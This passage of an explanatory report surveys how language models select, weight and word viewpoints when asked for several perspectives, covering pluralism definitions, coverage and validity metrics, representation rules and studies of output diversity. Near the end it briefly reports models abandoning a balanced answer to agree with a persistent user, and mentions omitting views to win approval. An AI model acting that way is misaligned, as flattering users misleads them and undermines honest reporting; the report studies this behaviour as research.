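# Which viewpoints a language model includes when asked for several perspectives

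## What a model decides when it presents several views

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people ask them many questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether to allow hunting, how to raise a child, or whether God exists. The reply often sets out several views instead of one. Computer scientists who study these replies borrow much of their vocabulary from political science and from research on the news media, where editors face similar choices when they cover a dispute.

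Suppose that a resident of a mid-sized city types: "The council may expand our car-free streets. What are the main views on this?" The reply opens with residents who want cleaner air and quieter streets, goes on to shopkeepers who fear for their trade, and ends with a short paragraph on disabled drivers who would accept the plan if it exempted them. Anyone who writes such a reply, human or machine, has to settle four things:

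1. which viewpoints to name;
2. how much space to give each one, and in what order;
3. how to word each one;
4. whether to tell the reader which is better supported.

This reply leaves out the taxpayers who would rather spend the money on buses, and it puts the supporters first. It could have called the plan "opening the streets to people" or "banning cars", and each phrase would leave readers in a different mood. It also doesn't address the factual question of whether shops in other cities lost trade. The choice of viewpoints is the hardest of these decisions to check by reading. Readers can see loaded wording in the text, but they will only notice a missing view if they already know the debate.

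"Decide" here means only that the finished reply includes certain views, in a certain order and wording. The model produces the reply a word or so at a time, and it need not have first listed the possible positions and then removed some.

### Viewpoint, stance, argument and framing

That reply contains three views if one counts groups of people, but two if one counts sides. Researchers have used "view" and related terms loosely, and Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026) reviewed 227 papers to clarify them in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*. They treat "perspective" as an umbrella term and arrange the concepts under it by how specific they are, with values and ideology at the general end and single claims near the specific end. In one of their examples, the writer of a short text opposes a gun ban, arguing that criminals would get guns anyway and that the ban would only kill innocent people.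 The table applies the main terms to that text, and its last row adds the meaning of "viewpoint" used in the rest of this report.

| Term | Meaning | In the text on the gun ban |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | A position for, against or neutral towards some target | Against the ban |
| Claim | A single statement, the smallest unit of argument | A ban will cost innocent lives |
| Argument | Premises together with a conclusion | Criminals get round bans, so a ban kills the innocent |
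| Frame | The angle from which a text presents an issue | Crime and security |
| Viewpoint | A position together with the main reason people hold it | Against the ban, because it fails to stop criminals and leaves others exposed |

A stance label leaves out the reason for a view, which is often what people are arguing about. Draws, Inel and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive Viewpoint Representations for a Deeper Understanding of User Interactions*, give the example of two statements in favour of feminism, that women should receive fair treatment and that empowering women would help the economy. A "for" or "against" label would not distinguish them. The paper's label combines a stance, on a seven-point scale from −3 (strongly opposing) to 3 (strongly supporting), with a "logic of evaluation", the standard by which the speaker judges the matter. It takes seven logics from communication science: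 inspired, popular, moral, civic, economic, functional and ecological. Any of these can support either side. For example, someone who calls equal treatment of men and women "unnatural" applies the ecological logic against feminism. A text may also mix several logics, such as a complaint that the treatment of women is both unfair and socially unacceptable.

Another way to capture the reasons behind a viewpoint is to split the issue into concepts. In *From Argumentation to Deliberation*, Plenz and colleagues (2025) score an argument's stance on each concept as −1 (against), 0 (neutral) or 1 (in favour). Two arguers neither agree nor disagree about a concept if one of them is neutral on it. In *How Different, or Different How?*, Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel (2026) use this scheme to separate viewpoints that differ in degree from those that differ in kind. For example, two people may oppose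 hunting equally strongly, one out of concern for the animals and the other out of distrust of the hunters, but a single scale from 1 to 5 would give them the same score. Five concepts with three possible stances each allow 3⁵ = 243 positions, compared with five on the single scale.

The same researchers also built a system that chooses viewpoints by an explicit rule, which language models do not ordinarily do. The system draws on a fixed collection of texts on hunting. It excludes every text that is too far from the user's own position, then picks the remaining text with the highest novelty, meaning the number of concept–stance pairs that no earlier text in the session contained. A text with five concept–stance pairs, three of them already shown, scores 2. With the single scale, each text has only one feature, its overall rating, so its novelty can only be 0 or 1. Once a text with a given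 rating has appeared, every other text with that rating scores 0, and no rule that uses only the rating can choose between them, even if they express different viewpoints.

An ordinary reply that says what supporters and opponents think covers both stances, but it may include only two of a dozen viewpoints, because people can share a stance for different reasons. With fine enough distinctions, though, everyone has their own viewpoint, and no reply could list them all. Pairing each position with its main reason is a compromise, and people will disagree about where one reason ends and the next begins.

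Framing is part of all these decisions. Daffara and colleagues, drawing on earlier work in policy analysis, divide it into selecting (what to present), focusing (what to stress) and embedding (what to present as the part and what as the whole). A model does all three even when it lists several viewpoints. If its reply treats car-free streets as a traffic question with some social side effects, a person who sees them as a question of disability rights will find that concern listed, but only as a detail of the traffic question. A single word can also frame an issue. In news reports about the killing of women, writing "dead" instead of "murdered" can hide the killer's role and shift responsibility onto the victim.

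### How a model learns to answer

In the first stage of training, developers feed the model a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) note in *Position* that this training pushes a model towards the speech patterns of the population that wrote the text. The trained model produces a set of probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer each time someone asks it.

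A model at this stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore adjust it, commonly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers and mark the ones they prefer. A separate model learns to predict those preferences as a score, called the reward, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers with a higher reward. Sorensen and colleagues object that this procedure assumes an "average" human preference and treats the variation between people as noise. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, share this concern but grant that a single target is useful when a system must eventually choose one action. That justification is weaker for a reply that only lays out positions, because the model does not have to choose between them.

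The company that runs a product can also steer the model without retraining it, by writing a system prompt. This is a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user usually does not see. A one-line instruction to present the main positions on any political question can turn a one-sided answer into a survey. Without such an instruction, a model that can present several views may seldom do so. An undated draft by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, distinguishes a model's capacity to reflect diverse perspectives when instructed to from the policy under which a developer deploys it.

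### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways for a model to represent disagreement fairly, one of which is listing viewpoints. Most later work has kept their terms for these. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the three with a hypothetical city considering more car-free streets, where 50 per cent of people want to expand them broadly, 30 per cent want to expand them with exemptions and 20 per cent want to keep current car access.

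Overton pluralism means including the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. In the example, the reply should set out broad expansion, expansion with exemptions and the current arrangement. The percentages don't matter as long as each position counts as reasonable.

Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully follows a particular perspective when a user requests it. If a user asks for an answer that puts access for people with limited mobility first, the model should reason from that priority throughout its reply. Adding a sentence about wheelchairs to its usual text would change the reply without adopting the perspective.

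Distributional pluralism concerns many replies together. If a thousand people ask the model for a single answer, about 500 should get broad expansion, 300 expansion with exemptions and 200 the current arrangement. In symbols,

P_M(y | x) ≈ P_H(y | x),

where x is the question, y an answer, P_M the probability that the model gives that answer and P_H the share of people who give it.

A model can meet one of these aims without meeting the others. A program that picked one of the three positions at random, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, would match the distribution of views in the city, but each resident who used it would read only one view. A model that always listed all three positions would meet the Overton aim but would not show which one is most common.

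The shares must also refer to a specific group of people, and Wu and Bodhwani insist that a claim about pluralism name that group, whether it is a whole population, a country or a subgroup. In their example, which uses invented numbers, 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another group of equal size choose option A. A model that reverses the two percentages still predicts the overall figure of 50 per cent correctly, but it is wrong about both groups.

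Overton pluralism is the natural standard for a request like the resident's, but it mainly concerns which viewpoints the reply names. It does not settle whether a position held by half the city should get half the space. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model might also state how much support or certainty is behind each answer, which would raise the question of which view is better supported. Wording is closer to the aim of steerable pluralism, since a model takes up a group's perspective whenever it writes a paragraph that speaks for that group.

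### Views the user asked for, and views the user did not

The resident in the example asked for the main views, but many people ask a direct question ("Should we expand car-free streets?") and get several views anyway. Most benchmarks in this field, the standard tests for comparing models, use direct questions.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built OvertonBench, which tests how many distinct viewpoints a reply represents. Their questions include "Is piracy theft?", "Do you believe in God?" and "Are 'soulmates' real?", none of which calls for a list. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, introduced PluralEval, which also tests open-ended answers to subjective questions, by comparing them with what crowds of people wrote. Hayati and colleagues (2023), in *How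 Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*, used a task closer to the resident's request. They had both models and people produce many differing opinions about a statement. The human writers had to give as many opinions as they could for each side, agreeing and disagreeing, with at least three per side.

A low score means different things depending on whether the user asked a direct question or asked for several views. A reply to a direct question can miss a viewpoint because the model took a side, gave a short practical answer, or set out several views and left that one out. Only the last is a fault in how the model selects views. When a user asks for several views, taking a side is no longer a sensible way to answer, so a missing viewpoint is much better evidence about the selection. Scores on direct questions are therefore a poor guide to how well a model presents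 several views on request. The two scores could differ widely for a model that gives its own opinion by default but surveys a debate well when asked.

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often score replies with an LLM judge, a language model that receives the question, the reply and written instructions, and returns a score or a label. The meaning of the score depends on the instructions. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), one set of instructions tells the judge to label a reply "yes", "no", "both" or "other", with "both" for a reply that gives information from the positive and the negative side. This label records only which stances a reply covers, so a reply with one reason on each side gets the same label as a reply with ten.

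Small changes in a judge's instructions can matter as much. The human raters for OvertonBench answered the question "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" on a scale from 1 to 5, and a judge can predict the rating that a given person would have chosen. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes changed instructions under which the judge rewards a reply for including the person's viewpoint among others, even if the whole reply doesn't agree with that person. If a shopkeeper's objection takes up one accurate paragraph out of five, she may well say that the reply hardly represents her, but she would agree that it includes her view. Both questions are reasonable, but their scores are not interchangeable.

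### Omission, wrong weight and caricature

A reply that presents several views can fail in three main ways, which follow from the model's decisions about which views to include, how much space to give each and how to word them.

Omission means leaving out a viewpoint that belonged in the reply. Poole-Dayan and colleagues give the example of an answer on climate policy that dwells on economic efficiency and omits arguments based on justice.

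A reply gives a viewpoint the wrong weight when the viewpoint's space or standing is out of proportion to its support. For example, a reply might give equal space to the claim that human activity is warming the climate and to the denial of that claim. Treating two sides as equal when the evidence strongly favours one is called false balance.

A caricature portrays a viewpoint in a way its holders would not accept as theirs, such as by describing opponents of car-free streets as people who simply love their cars.

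A calm, neutral tone doesn't prevent any of these problems, since a reply can be polite about the two views it mentions and still leave out the rest. Leaving a view out is not always a mistake, however. Daffara and colleagues warn against treating fringe or harmful positions as one more point on a spectrum, and they hold factual claims to a stricter standard than values, because a claim has to be accurate as well as different. The remedies can also conflict. In a reply of fixed length, every added viewpoint leaves fewer words for the others, and the reasons are likely to be cut first because they need the most words.

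## What would count as a good selection

To say that a reply left out a viewpoint, one needs some idea of which viewpoints belonged in it. Most later work takes that idea from Sorensen and colleagues, who start with a question x and all the answers y that someone could give to it. They call an answer correct if people can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Developers may add further limits, for example to keep out unsafe answers. The reasonable answers together make up the Overton window:

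W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}.

A model M is Overton-pluralistic if, for the questions it receives,

M(x) = W(x),

where M(x) is the set of answers in its reply. The two sets are equal only if every reasonable answer appears in the reply and no unreasonable answer does. The reply can be a list, or a single text that combines the answers.

The condition is meant for questions with no established correct answer. If the resident asks how many streets are car-free today, the model should just give the number.

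### When evidence and agreement conflict

A viewpoint can count as reasonable because evidence supports it or because enough people hold it, and sometimes only one of these is true. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, point out that the public's factual mistakes are systematic. For example, the median respondent in high-income countries underestimates the share of the world's children who have been vaccinated. Suppose someone asks whether their country should pay for vaccination programmes abroad, and a third of the public says no because such programmes hardly reach any children. Enough people hold this viewpoint for it to count as reasonable, but the evidence is against their reason for holding it.

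Choosing members of parliament by lottery is the opposite case. Suppose only one person in fifty would support it. Its supporters can argue that a lottery would produce a parliament that resembles the population, and that its members would owe nothing to campaign donors. Those are serious arguments, but too few people hold the view for it to meet the agreement criterion.

A viewpoint qualifies if it is either popular or supported by a sound argument, so the selection should include both the unpopular view with a sound argument and the popular view with a mistaken one. A developer who required both popularity and a sound argument would exclude both views. The looser rule suits a reply that surveys a debate, because readers may never have heard the unpopular argument and will meet the popular one anyway. But the reply should also tell them that the popular argument is mistaken.

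Both tests are vague as well. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping similar responses, and then polling again to see which groups have a minimum level of support, but they don't say what the minimum should be. If 8 per cent of residents oppose car-free streets because they distrust the council, their view is in the window if the minimum is 5 per cent but not if it is 10 per cent. The evidence test is hard to apply to values. Evidence can show whether shops lose trade, but it is hard to say what would be evidence that quiet streets matter more than convenient parking. Unless arguments count as evidence, popularity alone decides which values enter the window.

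Philosophers of education have a similar dispute about what schools should teach as controversial. Under Michael Hand's "epistemic criterion", an issue is not controversial if the arguments on one side are contrary to reason. The Holocaust is therefore not a controversial matter, even though a few people deny that it happened. In *Revisited*, Hand (2025) surveys the objections to his 2008 defence of the criterion and argues that one of them, the "value worry", fails. A rival approach relies on science for scientific questions and on community agreement for moral and political ones. Sorensen and colleagues' definition is looser than either, since it accepts evidence or agreement for any kind of question.

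### Coverage and validity

Real replies seldom match the window exactly, so researchers need a way to say how far off they are. Wu and Bodhwani give two formulas. Let O_H be the reference set, the viewpoints that people support or regard as defensible, and let O_M be the viewpoints in the model's reply. The vertical bars count the members of a set, and ∩ picks out the viewpoints that two sets share:

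Coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H|

Validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|

Suppose the reference set has six viewpoints and the reply has five, four of which are in the reference set. Coverage is 4/6 = 0.67 and validity is 4/5 = 0.80. Both equal 1 only when the two sets are the same, which is Sorensen and colleagues' condition.

The table compares this reply with two others on the same question.

| Reply | Viewpoints in it | Matching viewpoints | Coverage | Validity |
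|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reply above | 5 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| The same reply with ten more viewpoints | 15 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| A reply with one safe viewpoint | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

Adding a viewpoint can never lower coverage, because the size of the reference set is fixed and the number of matches cannot fall. A model trained only on coverage would therefore learn to pad its replies. In the second row, coverage rises even though only one of the ten extra viewpoints is a match and nobody in the reference group supports the other nine. Validity alone would reward replies that are too short, because a model can get a perfect score by naming one view that is certain to be in the set.

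Repetition can also inflate the scores. If the original reply restated one of its matching views in two other ways, and a scorer counted each version separately, six of its seven "viewpoints" would match and validity would rise to 0.86. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want scorers to remove duplicates first. Scorers need judgement to identify duplicates and to decide whether a sentence in the reply means the same as a viewpoint in the set.

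Neither formula accounts for how many people hold a view. The reply above misses two of the six viewpoints, so its coverage is 0.67 whether 2 per cent or 20 per cent of people hold each missing view. Both scores also depend on the quality of the reference set. For example, a sensible new argument lowers the validity score if nobody in the reference group thought of it.

### Whose judgments define the set

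Someone has to supply the viewpoints in the reference set and judge which of them are defensible. As with distributional pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani want researchers to specify who that is: an aggregate population (treated as one pool), a country or region, or a subgroup. A sample of Americans counts as an aggregate population unless the study sets out to compare places.

A reply's score can depend on whose viewpoints it is compared with. Suppose the five-viewpoint reply about car-free streets scores 0.67 against viewpoints from the whole city. Researchers then ask only disabled residents and find four viewpoints: that exemptions are essential, that exemptions never work in practice, that fewer cars would make the pavements safer for wheelchairs, and that the council should fix the buses first. If the reply includes only the first of these, its coverage for this group is 0.25, which the citywide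 score would not reveal.

Nobody seems to have measured how well models cover the reasonable views within a particular country or subgroup. Wu and Bodhwani searched for work public by October 14, 2026, and found 29 papers that had both a clear pluralistic aim and a human reference to test it against. Some papers had more than one combination of aim and reference, which made 38 combinations in all. Only 4 of these concerned Overton pluralism (covering the range of reasonable views), compared with 16 for steerable and 18 for distributional pluralism. All 4 used an aggregate population as the reference, rather than a country or subgroup. The entry rules were strict and one of the 4 was a borderline case, so the count doesn't prove that no such study exists. But claims about how well models cover "the" reasonable views therefore rest on pooled groups, in which a view common in one community can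 be too rare to register.

Wu and Bodhwani propose a benchmark in which researchers would put the same contested question to several well-sampled groups and collect viewpoints from each. They would also record which viewpoints each group finds relevant or defensible, including disagreements within the group. They could then measure coverage and validity separately for each group. Finer groups would have fewer people in each, so the reference set would depend more on who happened to answer.

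Some researchers define the window without a survey of opinion. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tests models on medical cases with two possible choices. For each case, the window consists of the values that favour each choice, and a reply is pluralistic if it discusses both sides before it recommends anything. The models did well, with an average coverage of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is not evidence that they would cover the views that patients hold, because a patient may have a reason that is outside the window.

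### When only a few views fit

A reply of ordinary length may have room for only three viewpoints when the window contains twelve. M(x) then cannot equal W(x), and coverage does not help in choosing which three to include, because any three of the twelve give 0.25.

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, take a rule for this situation from the theory of voting. They treat the choice of statements like the election of a committee, where each seat should stand for an equal share of the voters. Let there be n people and room for k statements, and let u_i(α) be a number for how well statement α captures person i's view. Each statement has to stand for n/k people, rounded up or down, and ω(i) is the statement that stands for person i. A set of k statements satisfies balanced justified representation, or BJR, if there is some way of matching people to statements for which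 no group S, statement α and threshold θ meet all of these conditions:

1. |S| ≥ n/k, so the group is large enough to deserve a statement.
2. u_i(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S, so the group agrees on a statement that it likes.
3. u_i(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S, so every member has to make do with something worse.

In a group of ten residents with the same proportions as the earlier car-free city, five want broad expansion, three want expansion with exemptions and two want to keep current access. Each resident rates any statement of their own position 1 and every other statement 0. With ten residents (n) and room for three statements (k), n/k is 3.33, so a group needs at least four people to claim a statement.

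| Three statements | Residents with no statement of their own position | Satisfies BJR? |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, exemptions, current access | One who wants broad expansion | Yes |
| Broad, broad, exemptions | Two who want current access | Yes |
| Broad, broad, current access | Three who want exemptions | Yes |
| Exemptions, exemptions, current access | Five who want broad expansion | No |

In the first row, the "broad" statement can represent only four people, so it leaves out one supporter of broad expansion. As the third row shows, BJR allows a reply that gives the largest camp two places and omits a position held by 30 per cent of the city. With five statements, n/k falls to 2, so at least two statements must go to broad expansion and at least one to each of the other positions.

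The equal matching protects the majority. Without it, the five statements could include one for broad expansion, one for exemptions and three for current access, since everyone would still find a statement they liked. Half of the city would then be represented by only one of the five statements.

Under BJR, if a minority has at least n/k members and they all like some statement, fewer than n/k of them can end up with a statement they like less. A minority of exactly n/k members might therefore have only one satisfied member. Smaller groups have no guarantee, and neither do larger groups whose members are too divided to like the same statement. BJR also doesn't depend on evidence, so a common misconception has the same claim to a place as a well-founded view held by as many people.

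A stricter standard would forbid any case in which a large enough group would all prefer some other statement, but Fish and colleagues show that this can be impossible to meet. Suppose there are three people and three statements, A, B and C. Person 1 rates A 2 and C 1, person 2 rates B 2 and A 1, and person 3 rates C 2 and B 1, with 0 for everything else. A second trio has the same pattern of ratings for three statements of its own. Only three statements can be selected for the six people, so two people count as a large enough group, and one of the trios gets at most one of its statements. If that statement is A, persons 2 and 3 would both prefer B. If it is B or C, a different pair would both prefer another statement.

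To find a set that satisfies BJR, Fish and colleagues use a language model in rounds. In each round, the model looks for the statement that n/k of the remaining people would all rate as highly as possible. The process adds that statement to the set, removes the n/k people who like it most, and repeats with everyone else. Fish and colleagues proved that the resulting set satisfies BJR if the model always finds the best statement and predicts every rating perfectly. Real models only approximate this. When OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted how people would rate statements about abortion, it put pairs of unequal ratings in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time.

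An August 2024 trial applied the process to abortion policy, using written answers from 100 US residents. It produced five statements: three in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one that expressed discomfort but wanted abortion to stay legal in cases of hardship. A new sample of 100 people rated the statements, with 20 people matched to each one. Of these, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was 78 when GPT-4o simply read all the answers and wrote five statements, so the process gained less than one might expect. The largest group with a complaint about the process's statements was five people who strongly preferred one that would make abortion a crime in all cases. BJR requires a group of 20, so they did not qualify for a statement of their own under that rule.

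*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes this as the only method so far with a provable guarantee of representation. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), extends the rule to statements of different lengths. A longer statement must represent more people, so a paragraph that takes up 30 per cent of the reply should represent about 30 per cent of the people.

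BJR requires knowing how many people hold each view, which M(x) = W(x) does not. BJR suits a reply about what the residents of a city think. It is less suited to someone who wants to know what can be said on each side, because that person may learn more from a rare argument than from a second version of the most popular one.

### Who draws the boundary, and for how long

In 1800, hardly anyone in Britain supported votes for women, so a model that listed only views with significant support would have left that one out. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that pluralistic methods still define what is "in bounds", and so may silence marginalised views. The evidence test offers some protection, since a view with good arguments can be included before it has many supporters, but only if whoever applies the test recognises the arguments as good.

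*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) accepts that pluralism needs boundaries, but argues that they should be set in public, with respect for people's rights, and be open to challenge. Decisions would be provisional, with stated reasons, a record of dissent and a way to revise them. For a reference set, that could mean dating the list and publishing the rejected viewpoints with the reasons for rejecting them. Such a list would have recorded that support for votes for women existed in 1800 and that someone had decided to exclude it, which would have made the mistake easier to find and correct, even though the view would still have fallen outside the range accepted at the time.

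Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, think it is a mistake to treat pluralism as a matter of listing views. A list, they say, has unclear and shifting boundaries, and it separates views from the social positions that produce them. In a hospital, for example, a clinician, an administrator and a patient advocate have different duties, which shape what each one accepts as a relevant concern or a good reason. They propose that the model reason from such roles. The system would record each role's duties, the kinds of evidence it may use, its relation to the other roles, and when it should defer or object.

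Labelling views by role would help with one weakness of lists. "Some worry about safety" is more useful to a reader who knows whether the worry comes from nurses or from the hospital's lawyers. But someone still has to choose the roles, which Ratto and colleagues call a governance decision. A hospital system with no role for cleaners will miss what cleaners think, just as a list would. The researchers leave building and testing such a system to future work, so there is no evidence yet that roles produce a better selection.

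### Harmful and false views

Placing a view in a list of reasonable positions can make it look respectable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support for each answer, which would reduce this risk, but they note that models at the time did this poorly. Ratto and colleagues would let a harmful view appear as a risk or an objection to address, without giving it equal standing.

Kazeev and Phan want models to be as competent as possible within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, rather than mainly to reflect what people happen to believe or value. They confine Overton pluralism to the wide range of value trade-offs that respect those limits. Under this proposal, a model would not include a false claim just because many people support it.

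The proposal works well when the problem with a viewpoint is a false statement of fact. A viewpoint is a position together with a reason, so a reply can correct the reason and keep the position. For example, someone can oppose paying for vaccines abroad because they think the money should help poor people at home, and no fact about vaccination rates refutes that. When people differ purely over values, as they often do about hunting, accuracy can't determine which views to include, so the reply needs some other rule.

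Critics can also object that the limits themselves reflect one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan address this objection in their paper. They judge accuracy by how well a model's claims and forecasts match the world, whatever people think of them. This answers the objection better for accuracy than for lawfulness, since laws differ from country to country and some are unjust.

They also count a reply as dishonest if it is strategically incomplete in order to win approval, as when a model drops a view because the user would dislike it. If a law requires an omission, they want the developer to read the law as narrowly as possible and to disclose the omission where that is legal. Similarly, when a safety policy removes a view, a model could tell the reader that it has left something out.

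### Neutrality

A further objection is that no selection can be neutral, because choosing which views are reasonable already takes a side. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) agree in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, arguing that the centre between left and right is itself a political position, that saying nothing tends to favour the stronger side, and that the ideal of neutrality rests on particular values, such as tolerance. Training data and human feedback also carry biases, and a model that is balanced on average can still give some lopsided answers.

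They still propose eight ways for developers to approximate neutrality, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Four apply to a single reply, three to the behaviour of a whole system, and one to all the systems people can use.

| Approximation | What it involves | A main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
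| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | It can confuse users or hint at a side |
| Reasonable pluralism | The reply presents all reasonable viewpoints | Long replies, and disputes over what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | The reply takes a side and labels its bias | The biased content can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | The system treats all users and similar topics alike | It can't adapt to a user's needs |
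| Reflective neutrality | The system mirrors the user's own leaning | It can reinforce the user's biases |
| System transparency | The developer documents the system's leanings | People who know of a bias can still be swayed by it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different leanings coexist | Users face contradictory answers |

Reasonable pluralism is close to the Overton standard. Fisher and colleagues rate it high on usefulness, fairness and the user's freedom to choose, and low on safety and clarity. They worry that a reply may include irrelevant material just to be complete, or may create false balance.

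They also tested which approach models took by default. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several reasonable views in 99.3 per cent of its replies. Meta's Llama 3.3 took a side without disclosing it in 8.1 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in about 21 per cent. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o labelled the replies, and human checkers agreed with its labels 75 per cent of the time. As with the "both" label described earlier, a reply that included only two of twelve viewpoints could still count as presenting several.

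Fisher and colleagues took questions from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and thought that a model should answer them directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead set out several views in 68.8 per cent of cases. If Fisher and colleagues are right that these questions have a settled answer, even a complete and fair list of views would be the wrong kind of reply.

Neutrality and coverage can also conflict. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that OvertonScore, the measure used in OvertonBench, has a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. A model that sounds neutral may be giving a cautious, centrist answer that leaves out the views on either side.

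A model may also list five views in a good first reply, then agree with the fifth after the user objects to the other four. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) saw signs of this in two leading models under prompts designed to apply pressure. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, they call pluralism "necessary but incomplete" when it means only combining the views of many people. M(x) = W(x) applies to one reply to one question, so a model could meet it every time and still leave a persistent user with a single view.

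## What shapes the views a model comes up with

The views in a model's reply depend on the text it learned from, the preferences developers later trained it to satisfy, and the wording of the request. The evidence is strongest for wording, because researchers can change a few words in a question and compare the replies. They can rarely retrain a large model to measure the effect of one training stage, so they mostly compare finished models.

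### The text a model learns from

If most writing about car-free streets discusses clean air and lost trade, a model trained on it will easily produce those two concerns, usually in stock phrases. The model may also have learned a rarer view, but that view will seldom appear unless the prompt makes it likely.

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett tested how much of an assistant's content is already present after the first stage of training. They compared base models, which had only that stage, with aligned models, which also had preference training. They gave a base model a few example questions and answers, along with hints about the content of the reply they wanted. Its replies were then as similar to the aligned models' replies as those were to each other. Because the hints partly determined which views appeared, this shows that the base model could produce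 those views, but not that it would have chosen them unaided.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how varied models' statements about the world are. They sent 27 models 200 everyday requests, such as a request for an essay, on each of 155 topics. They then split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. Their diversity score is

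D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of claims that fall in group i. Two equally common claims give a score of 2. If one of them makes up 90 per cent of the total, the score falls to 1.38, so a model gets little credit for a claim it hardly ever makes.

Most model families became more diverse between late 2022 and 2025, but none matched a simple web search. The top 40 Google results scored 3,110 on average, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. Larger models also tended to score lower than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more. These scores measure the variety of claims, so they don't show which viewpoints the models leave out. An essay on nuclear weapons can make a hundred claims about treaties and test sites and still present only the case for disarmament. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review,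 adds that outputs with more varied wording can still keep to the framing of the training text.

### What preference training does to variety

Earlier studies found that aligned models give less varied answers than base models, and *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* examines whether alignment removes useful content. The researchers drew five replies to each of 434 short questions about controversial topics from Meta's Llama 2, before and after alignment. For each pair of replies, they divided the number of word stems that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. The average rose from 0.17 to 0.36 after alignment, so the aligned model's replies were more alike in wording. But they were also about eleven times as long and far more often presented both sides, whereas the base model mostly answered either yes or no.

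On another 50 open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how fully the aligned model's reply covered each of five replies from the base model. When a base reply contained something the aligned reply lacked, GPT-4 usually rated that base reply unhelpful. The researchers concluded that alignment combines the useful content of many short replies into one longer reply and drops mostly poor material. On this account, the model loses distributional pluralism and gains Overton pluralism.

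This is good news for someone who asks once, but the test has limits. GPT-4 is an aligned model and might rate a serious but unfamiliar view as unhelpful. The label for replies with both sides, described earlier, does not count reasons. The Llama models in the test were small and dated from 2023.

### Different models, similar answers

If every model lists the same few views, asking a second model adds little. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored how similar pairs of replies were in meaning, using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The maximum score was 1. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

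These figures are less striking against a better baseline. Replies to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, but any two replies to the same request will be more alike because they share a topic and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Of 2,150 time metaphors from the original study's models, 90 per cent mentioned a river. People may mention rivers just as often, but neither study has a usable set of human answers for comparison.

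Many of those requests were also creative or practical, such as a description of iPhone cases. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, come closer to the question of viewpoints, because they compared models with people on contested questions. They took 195 debates from the *New York Times*, with 1,039 short essays by invited writers, and gave the same questions to five models from different companies. A further model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped. The score is the expected share of arguments with no match in a sample of m from the same group:

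U_m(G) = (1/|G|) Σᵢ C(|G| − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(|G| − 1, m − 1).

Here G is the group of arguments, dᵢ is the number of others that match argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With nine writers and samples of five, an argument that nobody else makes counts as 1. An argument that one other writer shares counts as C(7, 4)/C(8, 4) = 35/70 = 0.5, because half the samples that include one of the two writers leave out the other.

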